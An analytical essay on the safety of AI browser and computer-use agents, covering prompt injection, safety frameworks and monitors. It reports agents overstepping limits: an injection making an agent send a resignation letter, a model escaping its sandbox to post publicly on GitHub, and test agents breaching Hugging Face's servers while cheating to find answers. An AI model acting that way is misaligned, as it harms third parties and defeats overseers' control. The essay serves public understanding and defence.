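In December OpenAI updated the agent in Atlas because its own automated testing had uncovered a new class of attacks. For this testing OpenAI had trained a language model to act as an attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

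1. The attacker model proposes an injection meant to make the browser agent do something harmful, such as send an email or make a bank transfer.
2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had encountered the injection, and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
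4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker model more likely to repeat strategies that succeed.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the successful attacks, and uses the records to improve its monitors and other safeguards.

The attacker model has an advantage over outsiders because it receives the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. This reasoning reveals much more about why an attempt failed than a report of success or failure would. OpenAI can also spend more computing power on the search, and expects the attacker to improve as its models do.

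OpenAI said that the system found attacks that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, including some that steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. After the update, the agent detected this attack and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

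Each successful attack reveals a weakness OpenAI can repair, but a failed search does not prove the agent is safe. The attacker model may keep reusing strategies that worked before and never try a very different one that a person would think of. Anthropic wrote in November that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's examples suggest that people and automated systems find different attacks. OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the update made Atlas.

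In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but promised to make attacks harder and more expensive. It told users to limit the agent's access to signed-in accounts, check every confirmation request and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to handle their email as it sees fit. Experts told Nolan that the risks were "a feature not a bug".

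### Whether any failure rate is acceptable

Two days before Anthropic announced its pilot, Willison predicted that an agentic browser extension "cannot be built safely". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), he said Anthropic's approach showed more awareness of the risks than any other he had seen, but he considered 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and could not imagine releasing such a product without completely reliable protection. When Stuckey described OpenAI's layers of defence for Atlas, Willison replied that in application security "99% is a failing grade". He expected a motivated attacker to find any way past the safeguards, however obscure.

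Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that attacks would sometimes succeed and argued for several layers of defence, so that an attack has to get past all of them. Microsoft takes a similar approach. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it combines strict instructions to the model, a technique for separating untrusted text from the rest, and tools that detect attacks. Imperfect layers can still be worth having. If a million users each encountered one attack a year, attackers would hijack 112,000 agents at a success rate of 11.2%, 14,000 at 1.4%, and 800 at 0.08%.

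These averages apply to real attacks only if attackers use the same mix of methods as the test. An attacker who finds a method that works will use only that one, and it may succeed nearly every time until the developer blocks it. This is the best argument for Willison's position, because the average rate is then almost irrelevant to the person under attack.

The developers' best defense against a new attack is to detect it early and block it for everyone, so that it can harm only the users it reaches first. When American government experts reported flaws in ChatGPT agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But a criminal would try to hide an attack, so the damage depends on how soon the developer detects it and what the agent can access in the meantime.

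Willison thought that asking users to make the security decisions required for signed-in browsing was unfair to almost all of them. Evidence on permission prompts for coding agents supports him, since even professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic's support page, however, says that users remain responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including purchases and messages.

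The Decoder criticised OpenAI's comparison with scams for a similar reason. People can learn to spot scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. The Decoder therefore argued that OpenAI, not users, was responsible for fixing it. The criticism of the comparison is fair, but a complete fix may not exist for current models. If so, the developer's main responsibility is to limit what an agent can do when an injection succeeds.

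Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, took a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, an NCSC technical director, compared prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent the older attack completely by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which part is only data. A language model has no such division, so David C thought prompt injection might never be fully preventable.

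He recommended designing systems on the assumption that a language model is "inherently confusable", with ordinary software limiting the model's actions so that the limits hold even if an attack succeeds. He also advised organisations to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to log what the model does, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can reveal them. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

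David C endorsed a rule from a public exchange involving Willison: when a model reads something from an outsider, it should keep only the privileges that the outsider would have. Under this rule, a browser agent could read a stranger's email and summarise it, but could not then send messages from the user's account. That would stop the attack that produced the resignation letter, but it would also prevent the agent from answering email on its own. Logged-out mode comes closest to the rule, because an agent without access to the user's accounts has little that an attacker would want.

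The NCSC's advice is less absolute than Willison's, since it allows some uses of an imperfect agent and rules out others. By its standard, an agent that fails too often to be trusted with a bank account could still be acceptable for comparing products on public websites. Anthropic similarly advises strongly against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data, and suggests a separate browser profile that is not signed in to such services. People who follow this advice give up much of the convenience of having an agent in their own browser.

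Both companies have loosened some of their limits since the launches. Anthropic no longer blocks financial sites. Claude now asks before opening them, and Anthropic still forbids share trading. Claude's side panel in Chrome now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, and approves lower-risk actions automatically by default.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the company made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails, in February 2026. Each additional email from a stranger is another chance for an attack. In July OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports the company's explanation that the browser team was building improvements into the ChatGPT desktop app. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into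 ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the app supports signing in to accounts, as well as downloads, which the Atlas agent could not make. Anthropic loosened its limits after publishing much lower attack success rates, but OpenAI's posts on Atlas and its replacement give no rates that would show whether its agent had also become safer.

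## The charge that the launches abandoned earlier restraint

In 2019 OpenAI held back a program that could only write text. In 2021 its researchers argued that developers of more capable models should have to show that web access was safe. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Yet between October 2024 and December 2025 both companies released agents that could spend money, send emails and run code, while admitting that hostile web pages could sometimes take control of them. Both companies also loosened written rules that were meant to restrain the companies themselves. A critic could conclude that they were careful only when they had little to lose by it.

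The charge is that developers shipped agents before the safeguards were ready, dropped promises not to speed up AI progress, and gave agents autonomy they had once advised against.

### Whether the safeguards were ready

The developers' own figures support the claim about safeguards. Operator's model followed planted instructions in 23% of OpenAI's prompt-injection scenarios, and attacks on Claude for Chrome succeeded in 11.2% of Anthropic's tests. The day after OpenAI released Atlas, the company's security chief called prompt injection an unsolved problem. If "ready" means that a determined attacker would rarely succeed, none of these browser agents was ready. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's computer use.

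These figures do not show that the companies abandoned a standard, because neither had set a maximum attack success rate or error rate for agents. Critics can fault them for not setting one. The companies' formal thresholds concerned catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and both reported meeting them. The nearest earlier standard was the burden of proof that OpenAI's WebGPT researchers proposed in 2021, but they never specified what would satisfy it.

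Caution also differed more between products than it changed over time, and it did not decline steadily. Anthropic opened computer use to developers generally in 2024, but ten months later it limited its Chrome pilot to 1,000 people. Google restricted its browser agent to selected testers while offering its coding agents for free.

Reports about testing time are clearer evidence of a decline. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* adds that the Financial Times described a fall from months to days. These reports concern OpenAI's models in general. OpenAI's revised framework relies more on automated tests, so a faster review is not necessarily careless. But people need time to look for new kinds of attack. A single session of attacks led OpenAI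 to improve Operator's monitor considerably, and a shorter review allows fewer such sessions.

### What developers disclosed

Outsiders can judge whether safeguards are ready only if developers publish their tests, and most do not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. These were selected from 95 candidates and had to be general-purpose agents that could act with little supervision, pursue complex goals and change things through software. They also had to meet a test of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The general-purpose requirement excluded tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but Claude Code qualified because it can do other work through code.

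Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents from public sources, and another researcher reviewed every entry. They ran no tests of their own. Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries.

| What the Index recorded | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
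| Testing by an outside party | 3 |
| No published internal safety results | 25 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |

The Index lists four agents with their own system cards, from only three developers: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Another passage counts only two such cards.) Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one. The companies that attract the most criticism therefore also disclose the most. OpenAI's record is uneven, though, because it published a detailed system card for Operator in January 2025, but Atlas, which the Index lists as a browser agent, is not among the four agents with their own cards.

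An empty field means Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so the developer may still have run tests in private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four agents. They searched documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed information in other languages.

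The Index also missed some public information. Its entry on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent names only SecureBio as an outside tester, although the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI had also tested the agent. The entry records no known incidents, although OpenAI had disclosed in September 2025 that American government experts could take over the agent's computer. The researchers may not have counted this as an incident because OpenAI had fixed the flaw. The Index is reliable evidence that disclosure is rare, but weaker evidence about any single agent.

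### Promises about the pace of progress

Anthropic never promised not to speed up AI progress. In its 2023 "Core views", it said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. Launching the first frontier model with computer use in public beta fits poorly with that aim, but Anthropic had set no criteria for judging whether a launch met it.

Critics have better evidence in the companies' safety frameworks, because those contained written commitments that the companies later changed.

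In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Before training an ASL-3 model, it was to define the abilities that would require ASL-4 and design "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that show when a model is getting close to those abilities. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without keeping its commitment to define ASL-4.

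Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A revision in October 2024 had turned the levels into increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and no longer required the company to define each one in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the policy still lacked the warning sign evaluations. The evidence on whether Anthropic had hidden the change is mixed. A comparison document linked from the company's policy page discussed it, but the page's own list of changes did not point it out.

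The revision took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before Anthropic launched computer use. Anthropic did not need the revision for that launch, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained at ASL-2. The revision mattered for Opus 4, which could operate a computer and which Anthropic released without tests it had once promised. Anthropic said it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 safeguards, but outsiders had no agreed tests to check this claim with.

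OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It presented this as a response to changes among leading developers and attached four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

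The condition about overall risk is easier to meet after a rival has acted recklessly, because a second release then adds less to the existing danger. If several developers adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards towards those of the least careful company, although the promise to stay more protective would stop them from matching it. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without safety information. OpenAI did not follow that example, and the same month it applied its High biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent.

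In the same revision, OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had rated Operator above Low. The revision also added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

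Anthropic made the most important change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research group, explains the pledge, and PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's own statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

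Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

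Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the fixed trigger with a roadmap of safety work, risk reports and external review. A report can expose a bad decision without forbidding it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy through its own procedures, so the revision broke no rule. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing the pledge. The company had published three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026.

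The pledge to pause was the closest Anthropic came to promising to slow down. Anthropic withdrew it after the launches of 2024 and 2025, so the launches did not break it. The ASL-4 promise is the only one of these cases in which Anthropic released an agent model without doing something it had committed to do first, and it had rewritten that commitment before the release.

### Autonomy that developers had advised against

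OpenAI's researchers had earlier set conditions for autonomy but had not advised against agents as such. The 2021 WebGPT paper called for proof of safety. The 2023 practices paper recommended approval for high-stakes actions, monitoring, and a way to stop the agent, and Operator launched with all three.

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their controls after the launches. Claude Code now sends most actions to a classifier instead of the user, and OpenAI let users give cloud Codex internet access soon after its launch. Even these changes do not clearly contradict the earlier advice, because the practices paper recommended automatic monitoring alongside human approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so returning to manual approval would not obviously make users safer.

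Other companies went further. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. They place ChatGPT agent at levels 2 to 4, and Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, at levels 4 to 5. Once Comet starts a task, the user cannot easily intervene until it finishes. They found no published safety tests specific to Comet and no outside testing. Perplexity may have given its users less control than OpenAI did, but it did not write the 2023 recommendations, so it was not abandoning its own advice.

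### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers outside these companies advised against full autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, divides agents into five levels according to how much control people give the model.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
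| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how it runs |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to give it | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

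Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on the unreliability of language models. An error in a single answer does limited harm, but an agent that makes an error bases later steps on it. Each higher level of autonomy also gives the model more ways to act and people fewer chances to stop it. They examined 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and truthfulness, and found that the risks to safety, security and privacy all grow with autonomy. For example, an agent with access to a bank account for shopping could also empty it. At the highest level, the model can write code that its developers did not foresee, and it might override the limits they set. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, and concluded that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

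They supported this with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues accept "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control, and think they offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Operator fits that description, because it can click and type but has to ask before important actions. Coding agents are harder to place. They write and run new code, which puts them at the highest level in the table, but the paper's definition of full autonomy requires code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". Codex in a container without internet access would not meet that definition, while a coding agent with its sandbox and approval prompts turned off might, so the objection applies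 more to certain settings than to whole products.

People who favour full autonomy argue that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do mental work as well as people can, would have to be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AGI.

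Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the weaker part of their case. They acknowledge that assistance and sometimes efficiency increase with autonomy, but they did not measure how much of that benefit a slightly less autonomous system would lose. They also rely on human control to make the lower levels safer, but the approval rates for coding agents show how little control a tired user may exercise. Their reassurance that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously was quickly out of date. The paper appeared in February 2025, the same month Operator bought eggs for a journalist without asking him.

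### The case for AI that does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry mainly about future agents that surpass people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers train models to imitate people and to earn rewards, and neither method reliably produces the intended goal. An instruction may contain loopholes, or a model may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training.
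2. An agent can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it keeps running and gains resources, so self-preservation is likely to emerge even if nobody asks for it.
3. An agent that was capable enough could protect itself by preventing people from switching it off. Any bargain with people would last only while neither side could be sure of winning a conflict.
4. The result could be as severe as human extinction, and its likelihood is unknown. The precautionary principle therefore requires developers to evaluate the risk before taking it.

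Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger requires a system to combine intelligence, goals and "affordances", the range of actions open to it. They say removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. The launches of 2024 and 2025 mainly increased affordances, by connecting existing models to browsers, files and terminals. Bengio and colleagues warn that limiting an AI to the internet is a weaker restriction than it seems, because the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

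Their alternative, called Scientist AI, would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. It could also check the actions of an agent. In simplified form, the probability that an action *a* causes harm, given data *D*, is

P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(harm | *a*, *T*),

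where the sum covers all the theories *T*. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is short. Each extra bit needed to describe it halves its initial weight, so a theory with ten extra bits starts out 1,024 times less probable.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a job on a shared computer, and the evidence makes it equally likely that the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. If deleting the job would be harmless in the first case and certainly harmful in the second, the probability of harm is 50%, and a system with a 1% limit would block the action. An ordinary model might assume the job is the user's and confidently approve the deletion.

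Defenders of supervised agents can find support in the paper, where Bengio and colleagues accept that people might safely operate narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if the systems' knowledge and actions are limited enough. A browser agent that compares prices while signed out of every account comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but one with access to a user's email and any website does not.

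Another reply is that companies will build agents whatever anyone advises. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2025 when it called browser agents inevitable. Bengio and colleagues also think society may build them, and suggest that a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend people against a dangerous one. But they argue for an independent system to check agents, together with laws and treaties, whereas Anthropic argued for a public trial it could learn from.

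Scientist AI was also not an option for a company releasing products in 2025. Researchers had tested the underlying methods only in particular fields, on theories short enough for small networks, and had not yet shown that the methods would work on a much larger scale. A system that only answers questions cannot do tasks such as ordering groceries, and a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and carrying out the answers. As a first step, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models to check agents' actions, though they considered such models an imperfect substitute for Scientist AI because developers train them to imitate people. Anthropic's auto mode classifier does a similar job.

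### GPT-2 and the case for gradual exposure

In March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* gave OpenAI's account of why the company had become less cautious about releases. It says OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could use existing systems to practice for AGI but could learn little else about it from them. They would therefore treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2.

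OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It believes the way to make each new system safe is to learn from the current one while its failures are still tolerable, and that the gradual pace gives people time to adapt. The company concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added that future risks might become unacceptable, and that it might then test systems in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users.

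Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that he praised most of the post but rejected its account of the company's history. He argued that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Many security experts had thanked the company at the time for its caution. He also denied that any of this caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

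He was more concerned about the burden of proof. He thought the post made safety concerns look alarmist and implied that a company should keep releasing products unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

OpenAI's 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In them, OpenAI warned of misuse, such as fake news and spam, that does not depend on how AGI arrives. He overstates the continuity a little, because OpenAI did not adopt staged release until three months after it first withheld GPT-2. Some staff may also have held the view that OpenAI now describes, even though it was not in the announcement.

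Two versions of the post exist. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz quotes one in which the old view leads to caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The version on OpenAI's site calls the caution "outsized", says it produced safety lessons, and adds that OpenAI "initially" withheld GPT-2. Both imply that the company was more careful than the model's abilities seemed to require, but the version on the site is less dismissive and closer to what happened.

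If Brundage is right, OpenAI had been releasing models in steps since 2019, so it did not abandon a policy of withholding them when it launched agents. He describes a change in the burden of proof. In 2019 OpenAI delayed a model because it might be dangerous, but by 2025 it was treating release as the normal way to learn. ChatGPT agent is a counterexample, because OpenAI applied strict biological safeguards to it without definitive evidence that it needed them.

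People who praise OpenAI's earlier restraint can also forget how unpopular it was. Nolan recalls that many academics thought the warnings about GPT-2 were overblown, some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

Experts Nolan interviewed had doubts about gradual exposure itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said it works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. ChatGPT agent was a substantial change from Operator. It added a terminal and access to connected email, and within days OpenAI extended it to subscribers on much cheaper plans. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said gradual release may expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have fully dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless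 experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus thought companies should first test systems properly in a sandbox.

OpenAI answers that testing models only in sandboxes misses too much. In a review of its first two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other models, it wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it would have learned far less from research alone. In July 2026, after pausing access to a long-running model, OpenAI again defended iterative deployment in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), this time citing limited use inside the company.

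### Competition and influence

Developers also defend their launches by arguing that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the technology will arrive at about the same time, and less careful companies may have built more of it. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company. It is a weaker defence of releasing a product without publishing its failure rates, because publishing them would disadvantage a company much less than pausing would. The argument also fits some launches better than others. Anthropic could not say it was catching up when it became the first frontier developer to offer computer use in public beta, although it could expect rivals to follow soon. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition pushes companies towards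 more autonomous and more dangerous systems, but they see this as a reason for global coordination, since no company can escape the pressure by competing.

The remaining defence is that a company needs to be at the frontier to influence how others behave. Anthropic argued in 2023 that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers behind. There is evidence of such influence. Other leading developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI claims its own framework helped inspire safety commitments that 16 companies signed at an international summit.

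If rivals copy a company's promises, they may also follow when it retreats from them. Mowshowitz noted that critics of Anthropic's 2026 revision asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. The new laws limit this danger somewhat, because a company cannot rewrite them. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with those laws. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its voluntary rules in April 2025.

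## Whether early release taught developers what they said it would

Anthropic and OpenAI justified early release partly by what they would learn from it. In October 2024, Anthropic argued that starting on computer use with a weak model would let the company address safety problems before the stakes were too high. In January 2025, OpenAI argued that it could watch a small group of Operator users closely and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release. Neither company set a numerical target, but each argument implies a prediction that can be checked against later events.

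| Rationale | Prediction | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Developers get the problems of weak agents under control before agents become dangerous | Failure rates fall before stronger models arrive, thanks to safeguards that grew out of early use | Known problems return in a worse form in dangerous models |
| OpenAI, January 2025 | Use by a small group improves safeguards before wider release | Scores on the same tests improve, and OpenAI can trace the change to what users did | Scores stay flat, or improve only through internal work |

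Falling failure rates alone would not show that early release taught developers what they said it would, because models improve for many reasons and nobody can compare these agents with identical ones kept private. The best available evidence is a developer's own account of how a safeguard came about. Developers have an interest in crediting early release, so their accounts are most convincing when they name the observation that led to the safeguard.

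### Where the lessons came from

Some lessons came from customers, and others from staff, hired testers or outside experts.

| What the developer learned | What it did | Origin of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests | Anthropic gave most approvals to a classifier | Public use |
| People asked Claude to do abusive tasks on a computer | Anthropic turned real cases into tests for Claude Opus 4 | Public use |
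| Operator bought eggs without asking | OpenAI promised stricter confirmations | Public use |
| An attacker could take over ChatGPT agent's computer | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day | Government experts testing a released product |
| Professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands | Anthropic cited the result when it made auto mode the default | Hired testers |
| Operator's monitor missed about a fifth of injections | OpenAI raised its recall to 99% | Attack session before launch |
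| Claude took unauthorised steps to finish engineering work | Anthropic tested auto mode on the real cases | Anthropic's own staff |
| Atlas was open to a new class of attack | OpenAI retrained the agent | Automated attacker inside OpenAI |

Public use mostly taught developers what people approve, what they ask for and how they abuse an agent. In 2025, for example, Anthropic discovered the criminal and state misuse of Claude Code through activity on its own service. Developers learned about resisting hostile web pages more often from people or programs assigned to attack the agent. When Anthropic widened access to its Chrome extension in November 2025, it described training Claude on simulated web pages. Customers therefore seem to have contributed less to progress on prompt injection, the central safety problem of these launches, than developers suggested when they argued for early release.

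OpenAI's fullest account of learning from use concerns its own staff. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had given employees limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and that the model behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post a result only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the result to a public GitHub project. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the project's competition cited it.

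OpenAI paused access and turned such failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones low in severity. It then restored limited access.

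OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience supports starting with limited use, watching closely and keeping the ability to stop. But the users were employees, so it does not show that a company needs to sell an agent to the public to learn these lessons.

The same account suggests that the lessons of 2025 may not fully carry over to long-running agents. OpenAI found that checking individual actions is no longer enough for long-running models, because every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would have refused. Operator's confirmations and Claude Code's permission prompts both check individual actions, so developers spent much of 2025 and early 2026 refining a kind of safeguard that works less well for agents that run for days.

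### Whether the lessons came in time

Anthropic argued that the work had to happen before the stakes became "too high". By its own classification, the stakes rose in May 2025, when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Attacks on that model still succeeded 11% of the time with all safeguards on, and the Chrome extension did no better three months later. Anthropic did not report rates below 0.1% until 2026. "Too high" is vague enough to allow two readings. If it means ASL-3, Anthropic did not finish the work in time. If it means the models of 2026, which can break into other organisations' systems, then browser agents had become much harder to hijack by the time those models arrived, at least on Anthropic's own tests.

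OpenAI's prediction is easier to check, because the company ran several of the same tests on the January 2025 version of Operator and on ChatGPT agent, which reached a much larger group in July. Safeguards had improved in some respects before the wider release but not in others. The new agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions in its visual browser, but it asked for confirmation about as reliably as before and refused high-stakes financial tasks slightly less often. The clearest lesson OpenAI credited to Operator's users was about usefulness: many of their requests were better suited to the company's research tool.

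### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission during the companies' own tests. These incidents were a harder test of both predictions.

The largest known case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mitchell and colleagues at the company had argued against fully autonomous agents the year before. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to such tests. The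 breach did not affect OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot". The agents had mainly been trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Two models took part, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

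Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, three on 30 July and another in September, which Muncaster (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. They involved four Claude models and seven test runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and later entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January. In all four cases, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

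On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given it access.

Later reports suggest that these were the most serious cases among many. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These counts include events that varied widely in severity, so they are a better measure of how often agents overstepped than of how much harm they did.

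### Warnings that nobody acted on in time

The case for early release assumes that small failures give a company time to prevent large ones. OpenAI had small failures before the Hugging Face breach but did not use them to prevent it. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI shut down an affected system on 5 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, before its security leaders understood what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

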